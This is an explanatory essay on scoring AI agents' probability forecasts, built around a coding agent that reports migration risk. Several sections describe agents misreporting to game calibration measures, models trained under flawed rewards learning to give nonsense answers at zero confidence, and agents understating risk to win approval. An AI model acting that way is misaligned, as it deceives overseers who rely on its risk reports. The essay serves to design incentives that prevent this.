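Suppose the coding agent reports a 5% risk on 100 migrations and 12 of them fail. If 5% was right each time and the failures were independent, the probability of exactly k failures is

C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k migrations out of 100. Adding the terms from k = 12 upward gives 0.0043, or about 1 in 230.

This is the probability of such a bad record if the agent is accurate, which is different from the probability that the agent is accurate. A coordinator who tracks 50 accurate agents has a 19% chance of seeing at least one record this bad. The test also doesn't establish what the risk really is. If it were 10%, twelve or more failures would occur about 30% of the time, and a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 20%. The record is good evidence that the agent understates the risk,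 but leaves open whether these migrations are above the company's 10% threshold. (For failures that happen once in a thousand migrations, 100 forecasts would reveal almost nothing.)

The twelve failures may not be independent, since one faulty software library could have caused them all. Whether this excuses the agent depends on when it learned the results. If it made all 100 forecasts at once, it may have judged the average risk correctly and been unlucky with the library. If it saw each result before making the next forecast, it should have raised its numbers after the first few failures. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gets this feedback and still states the same probability every time is committed, by his own beliefs, to treating the outcomes as independent. In that case, the 1 in 230 figure still applies.

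Dawid's main theorem is that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid saw this as a serious problem for the theory of rational belief. It also gives a coordinator a reason to check an agent's calibration from the outside rather than ask the agent how well calibrated it expects to be.

### Calibration within groups

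A coordinator that pools several agents' forecasts can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose there are two coding agents, each agent forecasts an 8% risk of failure for each of its 1,000 migrations, and the company runs them all because 8% is below its threshold. If 140 of the first agent's migrations fail but only 20 of the second's, the pooled failure rate is 160 in 2,000, which matches the 8% forecast. But the first agent's failures cost the company $1.4 million, while postponing that agent's 1,000 migrations would have cost $1 million. Errors can also cancel out within one agent's record if the agent understates the risk for old databases and overstates it for new ones.

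The remedy is to check calibration separately within groups. *Multicalibration* requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap and might be defined by agent, type of database or size of change. Dawid's theorem supports this requirement, because a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on any subset of cases picked out by a rule that uses only information available before the outcome. A rule that used the outcome itself could pick out just the failures. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that nobody can be calibrated on every possible subset, since some subset will always happen to match the outcomes.

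Chance also affects measured calibration more when groups are small. Splitting 200 forecasts by two agents, two types of database and five levels of risk leaves about ten in each group. A coordinator with a short record of forecasts has to choose a few groups that matter for its decisions.

Comparing forecasters can expose miscalibration before anyone knows the outcomes. A calibrated forecaster's average report must equal the overall failure rate, so if two forecasters' averages differ on the same large set of cases, at least one is miscalibrated. In an example from Kong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, one model reports 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%, while a second model always reports 50%. If the coordinator has reason to trust the second model's calibration, it can move the first model's reports as little as possible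 until the averages agree. Under the Brier score, that means 20% and 80%, which preserves the first model's distinction between the two halves. Kong and colleagues used this method to correct instruction-tuned language models, using each model's original pre-trained version as the reference, and reduced Brier scores and ECE without using outcomes. The method depends on the reference being better calibrated, and the disagreement alone can't show that it is.

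### Why calibration is a poor reward

Calibration statistics help diagnose a forecaster's faults, but an agent can often lower its calibration error by misreporting. The simplest way is to give every job the same forecast. Hartline and colleagues show that for expected calibration error (ECE) and the other calibration measures in use before their work, replacing every report with the average of all the reports never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. An agent rewarded for a low ECE would therefore have good reason to stop distinguishing between riskier and safer jobs.

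A forecaster can become well calibrated using only the record of past forecasts and results, without knowing anything about the jobs. As Haghtalab and colleagues recount, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can shrink its average calibration error toward zero on any sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts.

An agent with perfect knowledge can also gain by misreporting. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, adapted here to jobs, the jobs come in rounds of three. The first fails half the time, the second never fails, and the third always fails. A truthful agent reports 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 rounds, the failure rate among the first jobs typically differs from 50% by about four percentage points, so the agent's ECE is about 0.013.

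A strategic agent can reduce its calibration error to zero. When the first job fails, it reports 50% for the second job, which it knows will succeed. When the first job succeeds, it reports 50% for the third, which it knows will fail. Every round then contains two 50% reports, one for a failure and one for a success, so its calibration is perfect. But its Brier score is twice as bad (0.167 instead of 0.083), and in about half the rounds it reports 50% for a job it knows will fail. Checking calibration within groups would expose the trick, because the second jobs that it rates at 50% never fail. Dawid similarly observed in 1982 that a forecaster might improve his apparent calibration by cheating, but that this would not make him calibrated on every subset chosen in advance.

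These tricks don't work on the Brier score, but it isn't a calibration measure. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, yet its average Brier score stays at 0.20 however long its record. Researchers have looked for measures that approach zero for calibrated forecasters, stay high for miscalibrated ones, and don't reward misreporting. Haghtalab and colleagues compute a smoothed calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts. The agent can't know which past errors will count, so it gains little by trying to cancel them. The expected error from truthful reporting is then within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

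Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful when the outcomes are independent and the agent makes all its forecasts before seeing any results:

- Pick a cutoff between 0 and 1 at random and divide the reports into those below it and those at or above it.
- On each side, add up the differences between reports and outcomes, and square the total.
- Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
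- Average the result over all possible cutoffs.

Chance adds the same expected amount to this measure however the reports are split between the two sides, so the agent can't reduce that amount by regrouping them. Under ECE, more groups mean more noise, so the agent can lower its expected error by merging reports. The guarantee covers forecasts of a single yes-or-no outcome. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that an agent choosing among several answers could still gain by misreporting if the coordinator applied such a measure only to the agent's confidence in its chosen answer.

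*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when results arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can be exactly truthful. Its introductory example has ten jobs (or any other number) with an even chance of failure, followed by ten that are certain to fail. About once in a thousand times, the first ten all succeed. A truthful agent's record then looks badly calibrated, because it reported 50% ten times and none of the jobs failed. If it keeps reporting 50% for the certain failures, its record will look perfectly calibrated, because ten of the twenty jobs will have failed. Such opportunities are rare, however, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

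A coordinator that only wants to reward honest reports can base the reward on a proper score, without any of these measures. It can use calibration statistics to decide how to correct the reports.

### Forecasts that change during a task

A coding agent on a long task can revise its forecast as it goes. It might put the risk of failure at 20% at the start, 50% after a test fails, and 10% once it has fixed the cause. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) covers how to score the whole sequence. Its target for the forecast at each step is the probability that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. In principle, one could measure this probability by restarting the task many times from that point.

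An existing measure, trajectory ECE, reduces each sequence to one number, such as the last, average or lowest confidence, and computes ECE from those numbers. Raghu and colleagues object that this ignores resolution. In their example, half of all tasks have a 20% chance of success and half have an 80% chance. An agent that reports the correct probability for each task has a trajectory ECE of zero, but so does one that uses forecaster E's strategy and reports 50% every time.

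Replacing ECE with the Brier score doesn't help if the evaluator reduces an agent's sequence of confidence reports to one number before scoring it. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 50% at the first step and then moves to either 70% or 30%. If the evaluator scores the average, a truthful agent is scored as if it had reported 60% or 40%. It would do better to exaggerate its second report to 90% or 10%, so that the average matches its current belief. If the evaluator scores the lowest report, the agent gains by claiming 100% at the start, because an honest 50% would remain the lowest report even if its chances rose to 70%. Scoring only the last report doesn't reward lying, but it lets the agent report anything at earlier steps, when a warning would be most useful.

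Their alternative, the *Trajectory Proper Score*, applies a strictly proper score to every report and takes a weighted average, with positive weights fixed in advance. At each step the agent's best report is its current belief, so reporting truthfully throughout gives the best expected total, even though all the reports concern the same outcome. By default, earlier steps count for more, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a four-step task.

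The proof assumes a fixed number of steps, but in the experiments Raghu and colleagues scaled the weights to each run's actual length, which can bring back an incentive to misreport. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of success, and takes 9 steps if it succeeds and 19 if it fails. The first report then has a weight of 0.2 in successful runs and 0.1 in failed ones, so the agent maximizes its expected score for that report by claiming a 67% chance of success. Giving each step a weight that doesn't depend on the run's length would remove this distortion.

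The experiments used one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, in a single agent setup. On 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, the model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Raghu and colleagues corrected these numbers by fitting a curve to the outcomes of other runs. The correction barely changed how well the numbers ranked successful runs above failed ones, but it improved the log version of the Trajectory Proper Score by 5.67. The log score heavily penalizes near-certainty on runs that fail, so most of this gain probably came from lowering those forecasts. The model's original confidence was badly calibrated, and it also contained very little information, since the corrected forecasts scored only 0.008 better than always stating the base rate.

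Runs that never finish need separate treatment. On WebShop, a simulated online store, 145 of the 308 usable runs reached the step limit before producing an outcome. Ideally, the evaluator would estimate each unfinished run's chance of success and weight the scores for success and failure accordingly. Raghu and colleagues used a simpler approximation and counted these runs as failures, which raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657 (higher is better) without improving the forecasts. Counting unfinished runs as failures also changes what an honest agent should report, from its chance of eventual success to its chance of succeeding before the step limit.

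## Extra penalties for overconfidence

A company that lost $10,000 on a migration after an agent put the risk of failure at 5% may feel that the Brier score penalized the agent too little. The agent's Brier loss was 0.9025, not much more than the 0.64 it would have received for reporting 20%. The company may be tempted to multiply the loss on every failure by some number w above 1 and leave the loss on successes unchanged.

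An agent with belief q that reports r then has an expected loss of

wq(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r².

This is lowest where its slope in r is zero, which happens when wq(1 − r) = (1 − q)r. The best report is therefore

r = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

The agent does best by multiplying the odds of failure it believes by w and reporting the result. If w is 3, an agent that believes its chance of failure is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should report odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. An agent that believes 5% should report 14%, and one that believes 50% should report 75%.

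If the company keeps postponing migrations whenever the agent reports a risk above 10%, it will now postpone every migration that the agent believes has a risk above 3.6%. When the agent correctly believes the risk is 5%, the company pays $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500.

The inflated reports can happen to offset a mistaken belief. Suppose the invented forecasters B and C from earlier had reported their true beliefs, and now face the tripled penalty. C, who was too optimistic, moves from 10% and 40% to 25% and 67%, which is closer to the actual failure rates of 20% and 60%. B, who was too extreme, moves from 5% and 75% to 14% and 90%, which makes B's forecasts for difficult migrations much worse.

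### When the coordinator can undo the shift

A coordinator that knows w can turn the formula around:

q = r / (r + w(1 − r)).

A report of 43% then becomes 20% again. This works if the agent has fully adjusted to the penalty, cares only about its average loss, and has no other stake in the report. A language model that was neither trained on the penalty nor told about it may truthfully report 20%. The coordinator would convert that to 7.7%, and the company would run a migration it should have postponed. A coordinator with a long record can estimate the right correction from outcomes, but then the multiplier provides no benefit.

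It is safer to put the conversion into the rule. The agent reports its belief, and the coordinator converts it to the inflated number before applying the tripled loss. Since the rule now makes the best adjustment on the agent's behalf, the agent can only lose by making its own. The combined rule is a strictly proper score. In Schervish's terms, it gives decision makers with threshold t a weight of

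2w² / (1 + (w − 1)t)³.

With w at 3, the weight is close to 18 for the lowest thresholds, 10.4 at the company's threshold of 10%, and 0.67 for the highest. The Brier score's weight is 2 at every threshold. The company can therefore penalize understated risks more heavily without giving agents a reason to inflate their reports.

### Asymmetric scores that stay proper

The company can penalize confident failures as severely as it likes and keep the score proper, provided that it also increases the penalty for unnecessary warnings. Suppose it keeps the Brier score's weight of 2 at every threshold and adds 20 between 5% and 20%, the range around its own threshold. An agent that reports 5% now loses 3.53 instead of 0.90 if the migration fails, and one that reports 20% loses 0.415 instead of 0.04 if it works. An agent that believes the risk is 20% expects to lose 0.46 by reporting 20% and 0.71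 by reporting 5%. The truth is still its best report, and the gap is eleven times as large as under the Brier score. The simple multiplier is improper because it increases only the penalty for confident failures.

Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) addresses a different problem. The usual scores are symmetric, so a truthful forecaster expects the worst score at a belief of 50%, even where 50% would be an unusual forecast. If one migration in ten normally fails, the uninformative forecast is 10%, not 50%. Winkler developed a family of asymmetric proper scores that measure skill better and make scores from different situations more comparable, and applied a quadratic one to a large set of rain and snow forecasts.

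The arch construction gives a quadratic score with this property. Let c be the usual failure rate, and let the arch peak there at a height of 1 and fall to zero at both ends. The losses are then:

- for a report below c, (r/c)² after a success and 1 + [(1 − r)² − (1 − c)²]/c² after a failure
- for a report above c, 1 + (r² − c²)/(1 − c)² after a success and [(1 − r)/(1 − c)]² after a failure

With c at 10%, an agent that always reports 10% loses exactly 1 on each job, whether the job succeeds or fails. An agent that reports 5% loses 0.25 on a success and 10.25 on a failure, and one that reports zero loses nothing on a success and 20 on a failure. If the coordinator sets a separate c for routine and difficult jobs, an average loss below 1 indicates skill on either kind, which an ordinary Brier score can't show. The coordinator has to fix each c before the forecasts come in and must not let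 the agent's own reports influence it.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2023) extends asymmetric scoring to forecasts of a whole probability distribution, such as one over the possible costs of a failed migration.

### Bank capital rules

Banks have faced a penalty for understating risk since the 1990s. A bank that uses its own model to calculate capital for its trading business must forecast its *value at risk* each day, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors then count the breaches, or days when the bank lost more than it forecast, over 250 trading days.

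The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts the international rules, sorts the counts into zones like a traffic light. Under its 2019 standard for market risk, the bank multiplies a model-based measure of its possible losses by a factor that depends on the zone:

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | green | 1.50 |
| 5 | amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | amber | 1.76 |
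| 7 | amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00 |

In the original 1996 scheme, the multiplier ran from 3 to 4. If breaches are independent, a bank that forecasts its risk accurately has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year and about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red zone.

The multiplier alone is too weak to stop a bank from gaining by understating its risk. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution, and it shrinks both its forecast and the measure behind its capital charge by 10%. It can expect 4.5 breaches a year instead of 2.5, and its average multiplier rises from 1.53 to 1.63. But the multiplier now applies to a smaller number, so the average charge falls by nearly 4%. And because the multiplier is capped at 2, a bank that reported almost no risk would face almost no charge. The deterrent comes from supervisors,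 who can make a bank with many breaches fix its model or stop using it. A bank that fears this has a reason to overstate its risk.

Studies have found banks both overstating and understating their risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, found that six large American banks mostly overstated their risk in the late 1990s. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that after a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk more often in the following quarter. The Basel rules create a jump in the benefit of underreporting, and they used this jump as evidence that banks were trying to save capital. The overstatement in the earlier study may reflect fear of the supervisor, but a cautious model would produce the same record. If a bank overstates its risk when capital is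 plentiful and understates it when capital is scarce, a regulator cannot correct its reports with a fixed formula.

### Charging for wrong answers

Many tests of language models do not penalize confident errors. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this accuracy-based scoring rewards unwarranted guessing and helps explain why models state plausible falsehoods.

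The 2025 version of their work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposes announcing a *confidence target* t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. A target of 0.5 makes an error cost 1, and a target of 0.9 makes it cost 9. (For 0.75 the 2025 text prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A target of 0.9 fits the migration, where wrongly going ahead costs the company nine times as much as wrongly postponing.

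The agent here chooses only whether to answer, so there is no reported number for a heavy penalty to distort. But the agent does have to know how large the penalty is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares an unstated penalty to an exam in which students are told only that errors will lose them some marks. It recommends adding explicit targets to established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches as right or wrong.

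Models may not follow such targets exactly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, when given no threshold, became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When researchers gave it a threshold, its abstentions depended on both the threshold and its confidence, but it gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about two thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold. A company that told this model to act only above 90% confidence should therefore not expect it to switch from abstaining to acting at exactly 90%.

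### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

A single confidence target teaches a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below that target. To get a number, a trainer can ask for a confidence c (which is 1 − r in a risk report) and score it as if the model had answered at every target below c and abstained at every target above it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that truthful confidence earns the highest expected reward however the trainer weights the targets, as long as no weight is negative. If each target t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

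That is the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), who reached it by a different route. They gave a language model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss of its stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true chance.

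The point for correctness is essential. Without it, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain whether its answer is right or wrong. A model can always get this maximum by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Adding the point removes this incentive under the Brier score but not under the log score, as the table shows. Each entry is the expected reward for a truthful confidence, and the top row is the deliberate nonsense.

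| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus log | Correctness minus twice Brier | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Under the log version, a model whose best answer is 60% likely to be right gets a higher expected reward for nonsense than for that answer. The break-even point is about 65%, compared with 50% for twice the Brier loss. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem: at any stated confidence, the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as the calibration loss for a right answer minus the loss for a wrong one. For the Brier score, that difference is never more than 1. For the log score, it grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no finite bonus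 is large enough.

The combined reward of p² gives a model less reason to improve on the hardest questions than a reward for correctness alone. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the combined reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone increases by 0.10 in both cases.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that high confidence would often be unwarranted. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

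| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| 1 if right, 0.5 for abstaining, 0 if wrong | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
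| Brier alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained on the Brier score alone was perfectly calibrated because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, even though its training started from a model that had already learned to answer correctly. Damani and colleagues prevented this by applying the Brier reward only to the words in which the model assessed its answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

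That separation was modest even for the combined reward. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.50 with correctness training and 0.69 with the combined reward. The average Brier loss fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% every time would have scored about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer claiming near-certainty, and only a small part came from stating lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones.

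Training on the combined reward improved calibration much more than prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyze its doubts before giving a number, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, and its answers were then less than half as long.

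The gains also varied. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. In a separate run on mathematics, the combined reward reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar question sets, the trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Results from a single test set can also be misleading. The correctness-trained model looked well calibrated on common-sense questions because its usual confidence of 85–100% happened to match its accuracy of about 90%.

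### Giving up on the hard questions

Damani and colleagues tested the flaw in the log reward with an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, which it could seldom do with much confidence. Under the log reward, it soon learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Under the Brier reward, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. The log reward did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, and they suggested that whether a model exploits the flaw depends on the questions and the model's size.

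In July 2026, Tan and colleagues showed that it does occur on realistic questions. They trained three small models, mainly Qwen 2.5 3B, under a range of rewards and broke the results down by difficulty. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA from which they had randomly removed two of the source paragraphs:

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
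| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier loss reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The break-even points predict the larger drop on hard questions, because a model gains most by giving up on the questions it is least likely to get right. This drop could be hard to spot in an overall average, especially if accuracy on easier questions were rising at the same time.

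The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but doubling the Brier loss did almost no harm on BigMath, an easier set. Accuracy may have collapsed on the harder set because the model began training below the break-even point on most problems and stopped trying to solve them before it learned how, but the experiment did not test this.

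Scaling down the log loss is a workable fix. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which lowers the break-even point from about 65% to about 1.3%. Accuracy then stayed close to that of correctness training on all four question sets. A trainer can close the remaining gap by limiting stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203.

### Leaning against overconfidence

A reward can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence and still make truthful reporting the best strategy. Tan and colleagues tested one such reward, the Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. It results from giving all confidence targets equal weight. If an agent's true chance of success is 70%, claiming 90% lowers its expected reward by 0.130, while claiming 50% lowers it by only 0.047. Under the Brier version, either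 error lowers it by 0.04. Stating 70% is best under both rewards, so a perfectly trained model would behave the same way under either, but the hybrid gives an imperfectly trained model more incentive to err toward caution.

The models mostly behaved as this predicts. Those trained with heavy penalties for overconfidence were less overconfident than those trained with light ones, and those rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where many answers had an invalid format.

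But the hybrid may reduce accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 3B got 33% of the easy problems right after training with the hybrid, compared with 53% after correctness training and 51% with the Brier version. This may be because an honest model's expected reward under the hybrid is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is even flatter than p² when p is small, so a model that rarely succeeds would have gained little reward from becoming slightly more accurate. Exploitation isn't the obvious explanation, because the hybrid never gives a worse answer a higher expected reward.

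### Agents that learn to predict their own failure

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it succeeded, while a question-answering model's answer can be checked at once. In October 2026, Hathidara reported results for the step-by-step training described earlier. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. It attempted each task six times, and the program compared each attempt's result and the quality of its confidence reports with the average for the six. A control model learned only to write its confidence number in the right format.

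Four versions of the calibration reward reduced the ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without lowering the task success rate of about 20%. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Long failed attempts contributed most of the steps, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. The trained versions had Brier losses of 0.044 to 0.054, while always stating a confidence of 5.7% would have given a loss of about 0.054.

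The better evidence comes from the first three steps of each attempt. Of the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. The AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control. The agent had mostly learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, none of the four versions met the standard he had set in advance for improvement. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the results of such comparisons did improve in the early steps, but he could not separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of better formatting.

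Two of the rewards included a bonus that changed which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward. Hathidara added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. This bonus is largest at 50%. Combined with the plain Brier reward, it makes the best stated confidence (p + 0.2)/1.4, where p is the true chance of success, so an agent certain to fail should still claim a 14% chance of success. For a success rate of 5.7%, the formula predicts an average confidence of about 18%, and the trained agent's average was 16%. The average was about 8% for the versions that instead rewarded differences from the group's average confidence.

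The "balanced" Brier reward, another variation, is a weighted penalty like the one that opened this section. It gives the successes and the failures within a group of attempts equal total weight, so if one attempt in six succeeds, its error counts five times as much as each failure's. At the first step, when all the attempts look alike, the best single confidence is therefore 50% instead of 17%, and it stays at 50% for any other mix of successes and failures. The balanced versions nevertheless had almost the same ECE as their unbalanced counterparts. Groups in which every attempt failed may have helped, because they have no successes to balance the failures and so still push confidence toward zero. Each version had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

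In earlier tests on recorded attempts from WebShop, Hathidara compared six forms of reward and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with widely overlapping margins of error. One of the six was absolute error, which is improper. Its AUROC doesn't show that it is safe to use for risk reports, because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. An agent that stated 1% for every plan with a 10% risk and 2% for every plan with a 30% risk would have the same AUROC as one that reported the true risks, but the company would run all of its plans.

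## When the report decides whether the agent may act

A coding agent has more at stake than its score when the company uses its report to decide whether the migration goes ahead. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, illustrates the conflict with a small-town mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. If the mayor also pays by a proper score, the forecaster can earn money from both the score and the kickback, but only the score gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly.

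Wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, she will find out whether it rained, but a company that postpones a migration doesn't normally find out whether the migration would have failed. The remedies for this conflict depend on knowing that outcome, so suppose the company rehearses every postponed migration on a copy of the database and treats the result as the outcome.

### How large a misreport pays

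Let approval be worth b to the agent, and let the agent lose η times its Brier score. Reporting r instead of its belief q then adds η(r − q)² to its expected loss. If the agent has to shift its report by d to win approval, it gains b and pays ηd², so the misreport is profitable whenever

b > ηd².

Zhou and colleagues prove this for agents that compete for a limited number of places, and the same argument works for a fixed approval threshold. With b at 0.05 and η at 1, the agent gains from any shift of less than about 0.22.

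Suppose the company charges the agent's developer $1,000 per unit of Brier score, and the developer makes a $50 profit on each migration that goes ahead. This is the same ratio of b to η. The company approves migrations with a stated risk below 10%, so the developer gains from an agent that reports just under 10% whenever the actual risk is between 10% and about 32%. A migration with a 30% risk has an expected loss of $3,000, three times the cost of postponing it.

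A heavier charge for inaccuracy reduces the problem slowly. Halving the largest profitable shift takes four times the charge, and bringing it down to one percentage point takes $500,000 per unit. At that rate, an agent that correctly and honestly reports a 5% risk costs its developer $23,750 per forecast on average. No finite charge removes the incentive, because approval is worth a fixed amount while the cost of a shift shrinks with the square of its size. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't remove the incentive either. Boutilier points out that an expert who is fairly sure where the threshold lies will still misreport beliefs close to it.

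Instead of using a threshold, the company could approve each migration at random, with a probability equal to its stated chance of success. The agent would then do best by always reporting a risk 2.5 points below what it believes, and the company could add the 2.5 points back. But the company would run about half of the migrations that have a 50% risk. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a straight-line rule like this is never the best one for the company, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the agent. A rule that separates good plans from bad ones has to change the chance of approval more sharply at some levels of reported risk than at others, so the company's attempt to decide well leads the agent to distort its reports by different amounts.

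Training can push an AI system to overstate its confidence without the system planning to. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyze a model rewarded both for accuracy and for acting without human approval. Under certain assumptions about how the model varies its reports during training, they prove that honest reporting is not a stable end point if the reward gives any positive weight to autonomy, because each training step from there pushes stated confidence upward. They also show that when an agent's best plan is too risky to be approved, the agent must propose it honestly and accept a refusal, propose it and understate the risk, or propose a safer but less useful plan.

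The usual calibration statistics may not reveal the misreporting, because an agent can stay perfectly calibrated by always reporting its average risk, as forecaster E did. If half of its migrations have a 4% risk and half a 14% risk, reporting 9% for all gets every one approved, although the company should postpone the riskier half. Lovén and colleagues use such an agent to explain why they require each report to match the agent's chance of success.

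### Paying for the value of the decision

Boutilier removes the agent's interest in the decision. The agent's total payoff is the payment the company designs plus whatever the decision is worth to the agent. Honesty is the best policy exactly when this total is a proper score, so the payment has to be

a proper score − the value to the agent of the decision taken.

Every payment of this form works, and no other does. If the proper score is strict, the truthful report is the only best one.

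In the migration example, the company keeps the Brier charge and also deducts $50 whenever it approves a migration. Approval then doesn't change the developer's profit, so its earnings depend only on the accuracy of its report. If the developer earned its $50 only when a migration succeeded, the company would deduct $50 only then. The engineer who gets woken up when the database goes down has the opposite interest, so the company would pay her for the lost night whenever an approved migration failed.

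Instead of announcing its threshold, the company can publish the scoring formula, promise to deduct the value of whatever it decides, and show the agent the decision afterwards.

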